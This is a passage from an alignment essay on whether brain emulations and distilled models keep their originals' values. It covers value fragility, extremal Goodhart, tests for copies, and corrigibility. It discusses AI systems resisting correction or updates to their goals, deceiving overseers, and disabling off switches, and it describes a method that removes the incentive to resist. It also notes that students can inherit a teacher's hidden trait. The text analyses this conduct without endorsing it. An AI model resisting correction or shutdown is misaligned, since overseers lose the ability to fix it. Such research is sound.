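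With enough effort, a laboratory could establish the first premise fairly well for a fly or a language model, within a stated range of situations. An emulated person would be harder to test, because people may behave better than usual when they know they are being tested.

### Whether untested dispositions survive too

Two systems can agree on every familiar case and still disagree elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) quotes the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area, which serve the same stations along one stretch and then head for opposite sides of the map. Under utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities alike, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, because people developed these theories to fit the same everyday judgments. In extreme cases, the theories lead to very different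 conclusions.

Carlsmith also quotes an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that suggests values are more vulnerable to this problem than abilities. Experience can reveal a wrong belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but a wrong goal that fits all the test cases produces no such mistakes. Similarly, a copied fly that misjudges distances will bump into things, but one that has lost its aversion to a smell will show no sign of the loss until it encounters that smell.

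Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that developers train until they pass tests. An emulation can instead pass by reproducing the mechanism that made the original behave as it did. If no one has adjusted the copy to pass, it has few ways to do so without having much of that mechanism, and the mechanism should also work in situations that no one tested.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of surviving values if the copy was fitted using similar tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy has a 50 percent chance of having kept a general disposition to avoid poisons, and would pass a set of tests 95 percent of the time if it had. A fitted copy without the disposition might still pass 90 percent of the time because its makers trained it on similar tests, while an unfitted copy without it might pass only 10 percent of the time. A pass would then raise the chance that the copy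 has the disposition from 50 percent to 51 percent if it was fitted, and to 90 percent if it was not.

Tests showing that a copy shares the original's mechanism are evidence only about dispositions that depend on the parts the tests exercised. In Shiu's model of the fruit fly brain, most neurons stayed silent during simulated feeding, so the model's accurate predictions about responses to sugar are no evidence that it would reproduce courtship. Software engineers record which lines of a program their tests execute so they can find the parts that were never tested. Experimenters could likewise record which simulated neurons fired during testing, and treat any disposition that depends on the others as untested.

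Even the neurons that did fire may behave differently in another state, as crab stomach circuits did when warmed. The second premise is therefore most plausible for an unfitted copy, in circuits that the tests used and under similar conditions. It is much less plausible for a distilled model, which reproduces its teacher's outputs but may work quite differently inside.

### Whether values are dispositions

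A fly's values can be treated as dispositions towards outcomes, but some philosophers hold that a person's values must also be dispositions the person would endorse on reflection. On that view, a copy could want the same things as the original today but have different values, because it would endorse different things on reflection.

A man who eats meat but feels uneasy about it might, after a year of reading and thinking, decide that it is wrong and stop. A copy of him that began with slightly less unease might find an excuse early on and never return to the question. On the day of copying, the two would have ordered the same meals and given much the same answers to a questionnaire about food.

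Carlsmith gives a reason to take such cases seriously. He quotes Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects the first AI minds to be piles of interconnected kludges whose behaviour will depend on exactly how they resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith points out that human minds seem to be like this too. If so, a small copying error could change the outcome of a long process of reflection.

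The obvious defence is that a tendency to endorse or reject one's own desires after reflection is itself a disposition, so values would still be dispositions, just more complicated ones. This defence preserves the third premise but makes the first two harder to satisfy. Experimenters would have to test how the copy responds to arguments over months or years, and the only proper comparison is with the original, who may have died in the scan.

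Reflection might instead make copying errors smaller. If people who start with somewhat different attitudes tend to reach the same conclusions, the copy in the example would eventually agree with the original. Carlsmith considers such convergence a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. There is no comparable evidence from flies.

A faithful copy also keeps any flaws in how the original reflects. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, lists ways in which people's preferences may differ from their true values. For example, people may give too much weight to a current ideology or avoid arguments against their moral beliefs. If a person's real values are those they would hold without such faults, a perfect copy of their present dispositions is not yet a copy of their values, though it has the same chance as the original of discovering them.

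### Whether small differences stay small

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* argues that leaving out one part of human values could ruin the result. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as though it has made discoveries and helped friends, but has done neither. LessWrong's *Complexity of Value* compares such losses to getting one digit of a ten-digit phone number wrong, which does not connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar to their friend.

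Yudkowsky claims that more than one kind of error would be this bad, but not that every error would be. Carlsmith reports the researcher Katja Grace's objection that the examples are rather specific kinds of small differences. Each removes a whole component of what people value, while a copying error might only make a component somewhat stronger or weaker.

A simple model shows why this distinction matters. Suppose the original divides its time between friendship and discovery, in shares $x$ and $y$, and values the result at $\sqrt{xy}$. Its best choice is to split its time equally. A copy that gives friendship slightly too much weight, valuing the result at $x^{0.55}y^{0.45}$, spends 55 percent of its time on friendship. By the original's standard, that is only 0.5 percent worse than the best choice. But a copy that cares only about friendship spends no time on discovery, and by the original's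 standard the result is worth nothing.

Some errors do no harm until the copy has more options. Suppose a copy counts an imaginary friend as 1 percent as good as a real one. While both take the same effort to obtain, it always chooses real friends. If technology then makes imaginary friends 1,000 times easier to obtain, effort spent on them brings ten times as much of what the copy values as effort spent on real friends, and it gives up real friends entirely. Carlsmith describes this general problem, known as extremal Goodhart. Two measures of value can agree over a limited range of options but disagree when someone searches a far larger range for whatever scores highest on one of them.

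This kind of error could hardly matter in an emulated fly in a small arena, because the fly has few options, but it could matter a great deal in an emulated person who gained superhuman abilities. The amount of error that is tolerable therefore depends partly on how much power the copy will have.

Carlsmith points out that the fragility argument, without limits, would apply to the differences between any two people, and even to one person before and after reading a book or falling in love. He does not accept that the argument reaches that far, and thinks a great many people would shape the future far better than a machine that cares only about making paperclips. This supports using ordinary change in a person as the standard for judging copying errors.

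Copying can cause both mild and severe errors, though, and blocking a few cells was enough to reverse a preference in living flies. The fly results therefore don't show that copying errors will be mild.

#### Correcting the errors

A copy with slightly wrong values might notice the problem and help to fix it. Paul Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, makes this argument about AI systems that accept correction and help their overseers stay informed and in control. Even an AI with only a rough idea of what people want can predict that they would object to being deceived or to having the off switch disabled, and that they would want it to understand their wishes better. Christiano concludes that a range of imperfect starting points leads towards acceptable behaviour, so developers only have to get the AI's values close enough for this process to begin.

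The disagreement with Yudkowsky can be put in terms of a multiplier. Let $d_0$ be the initial difference in values and suppose each round of learning multiplies it by $k$, so that after $t$ rounds

$$d_t = k^t d_0$$

If a difference starts at 1 percent and each round multiplies it by $k$, then after 50 rounds it is about 0.005 percent for $k = 0.9$ and 117 percent for $k = 1.1$. Whether $k$ is above or below 1 therefore matters much more than the copy's initial accuracy.

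Christiano's argument applies less well to an emulated person than to an AI designed to accept correction. He warns that if an AI accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with its overseer, a slight difference in those goals could make the two adversaries. An emulated person is likely to accept correction only on those terms, since few people want someone else to rewrite their values. A copy whose values had changed might well think the original had been mistaken.

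Developers may be able to design this resistance out of some AI systems. Many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses this with a method that has the AI predict the reward it would get if it could prevent an update without penalty, then bases its reward on that prediction when it accepts the update. The AI then has nothing to gain by resisting. The method worked in two experiments in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. An emulation has no single reward that developers could replace in this way, because its goals are spread across its wiring.

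Dai asks whether there is a similar valley around human values themselves. If there were, people and their copies could start with somewhat distorted values and still arrive at the right ones. One reader replied that the valley is probably wide in some directions and narrow in others. On this view, a sound way of learning and reasoning has to survive, because it lets someone find and correct mistakes about particular values. Dai doubts that humanity will be careful enough, because so few people study the question.

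For copies, this reply depends on learning, and in Minnick's fly an error disrupted learning without changing the fly's existing preference. A sceptical post from 2026 suggests that people may be similar. Patients who lose much of their brain tissue can often still think and speak, but drugs such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a lack of sleep disrupts their consolidation. According to the post, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably resemble a person after long exposure to a drug, recognisably the same but with a changed personality.

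The people running a copy could correct it without relying on its own learning. They could save its initial state, compare its later choices with that record and restart it if those choices drifted. This works only while these people can still recognise a harmful change and the copy can't stop them from reversing it. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible for a closely supervised copy with little power than for one that acts alone.

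### Whether emulations would be safer than other AI

AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* says an AI built from a copied person would probably be easier to align in some ways. It also reports Yudkowsky's view that emulations are probably safer, though unlikely. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says a true human emulation could be very helpful, perhaps by making itself smarter and then stopping other AI from killing everyone. The organiser of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about one plan for emulating people, thought the plan was "huge if true".

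In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers three possible advantages of brain emulation, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 27*: people understand how human minds perform, emulations would inherit human values, and the transition to superhuman intelligence might be slower. The corresponding objections are that nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave, that humans are often not very nice, and that a slower transition could leave many competing powers instead of one. A second dangerous transition might also come later, when emulations built more efficient AI of other kinds.

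According to Grace's summary, inheriting human values might take higher fidelity than doing useful work. A company that wanted an emulated programmer could stop improving the copy once it wrote good code, even if the copy no longer cared about anyone. Commercial testing would then favour copies that kept the original's abilities, whether or not they kept its values.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) thinks a sufficiently accurate emulation could in principle keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he expects cruder methods to come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". He thinks that before then, the research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain.

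This is also the main worry in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which estimates that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be quite bad, because the partial results would speed up other AI. One commenter on that post mostly agrees but considers some work on whole-brain wiring maps beneficial. *Digital people could make AI safer* is more hopeful about partial progress. It concedes that digital people seem a long way off, but suggests that the neuroscience behind them could help with alignment earlier, for instance through better connections between brains and computers.

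The sceptical post from 2026 gives further reasons to think the safety case is weak. It puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest unless advanced AI speeds up the work, and estimates that each emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. It also says an emulated person could quite possibly be effectively drunk or insane, because small chemical changes can greatly alter a person's thinking. Developers can also inspect and test language models far more thoroughly than they could a copied brain. The speed of AI development made Schons doubt his early hope for emulation.

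The post adds that language models already represent human values in detail, so researchers would not need an emulation to study them. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to learn what people value, but a weaker one for those who want a system that cares about the same things, since a model can describe a value accurately without having it.

These arguments depend on fidelity to very different degrees.

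| Argument | Fidelity it requires |
|---|---|
| An emulation would have human values | High, for both values and learning |
| A trusted person could supervise AI as many copies | High, and for that particular person |
| People understand how human minds perform | Enough to behave as humans typically do |
| A crude copy would be distorted or insane | Applies only if fidelity is low |
| Partial results would speed up other AI | None, since it applies even if nobody finishes an emulation |
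| Emulations will arrive too late and cost too much | None, since it applies even to a perfect copy |
| Power would corrupt an emulated person | Applies even to a perfect copy |

Almost every step in the argument for emulation as a source of safe AI assumes high fidelity. Most objections to it apply even if the copies are accurate, so a laboratory that proved its copies were accurate would answer only one of them. That objection is still important, because a distorted mind with human abilities could be more dangerous than no emulation.

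### Tests that would bear on values

Putting two goals in conflict measures how strongly a copy holds each, which testing either alone cannot do. Suppose an original fly has a valence of 1.41 for an odour and its copy has 0.44, the value at which Minnick's trained flies all still arrived. An experimenter then adds a threat that lowers the valence by 1.0. If the two effects add, the original's valence falls to 0.41 and it still approaches, while the copy's falls to −0.56 and it turns away. By raising the threat in steps, the experimenter could find the point at which each fly turns away and compare the two.

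With people, the conflict might be between keeping a promise and helping a stranger. Either choice should require giving something up, because people can easily say they support both values but trade them off very differently in practice.

Unfamiliar situations test whether the copy has the original's disposition or only its habits. They need to differ from anything used to fit the copy, and to include different states, such as hunger and heat, as well as different objects. A situation is unfamiliar to a living original only once, so an experimenter can't repeat it to find out how much the animal's response varies by chance. The experimenter can instead use many new situations, once each, and compare the overall pattern of choices between the original and the copy.

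A test of how a copy learns should check whether rewards and punishments change it about as much as they would change the original, whether it responds to the same things, and whether it changes back when the evidence does. A laboratory could train an animal on one odour before scanning it, then train the copy on a similar odour that the animal had never smelled. The laboratory could repeat the copy's training hundreds of times from the same starting point and check whether the animal's one learning history falls within the range of the copy's.

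When the original is no longer available, separate teams can make independent copies from the same brain images and compare them. If two copies choose differently between the same two options, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose each copy makes the wrong choice in a proportion $e$ of situations, independently of the other. They will then disagree in a proportion

$$D = 2e(1-e)$$

of situations. If they disagree 18 percent of the time, each is probably wrong about 10 percent of the time, assuming that both are right more often than not.

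Agreement between copies is much weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Suppose both teams use the same average for a cell type, and this makes both copies choose wrongly in the same 5 percent of situations. If each copy still errs independently in 10 percent of the remaining situations, the copies disagree in about 17 percent of all situations, slightly less often than before, but each is now wrong in 14.5 percent. The teams should therefore use different segmentation software, different proofreaders and different methods of filling in missing values. They can't avoid sharing the images, because a brain can be sliced only once, and a section lost under the microscope will be missing from every copy.

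Developers can compare distilled models in the same way, by training several students from one teacher. The students should start from different base models. If they all share the teacher's base model, they may all pick up the same hidden trait from the teacher, and comparing them would not reveal it.
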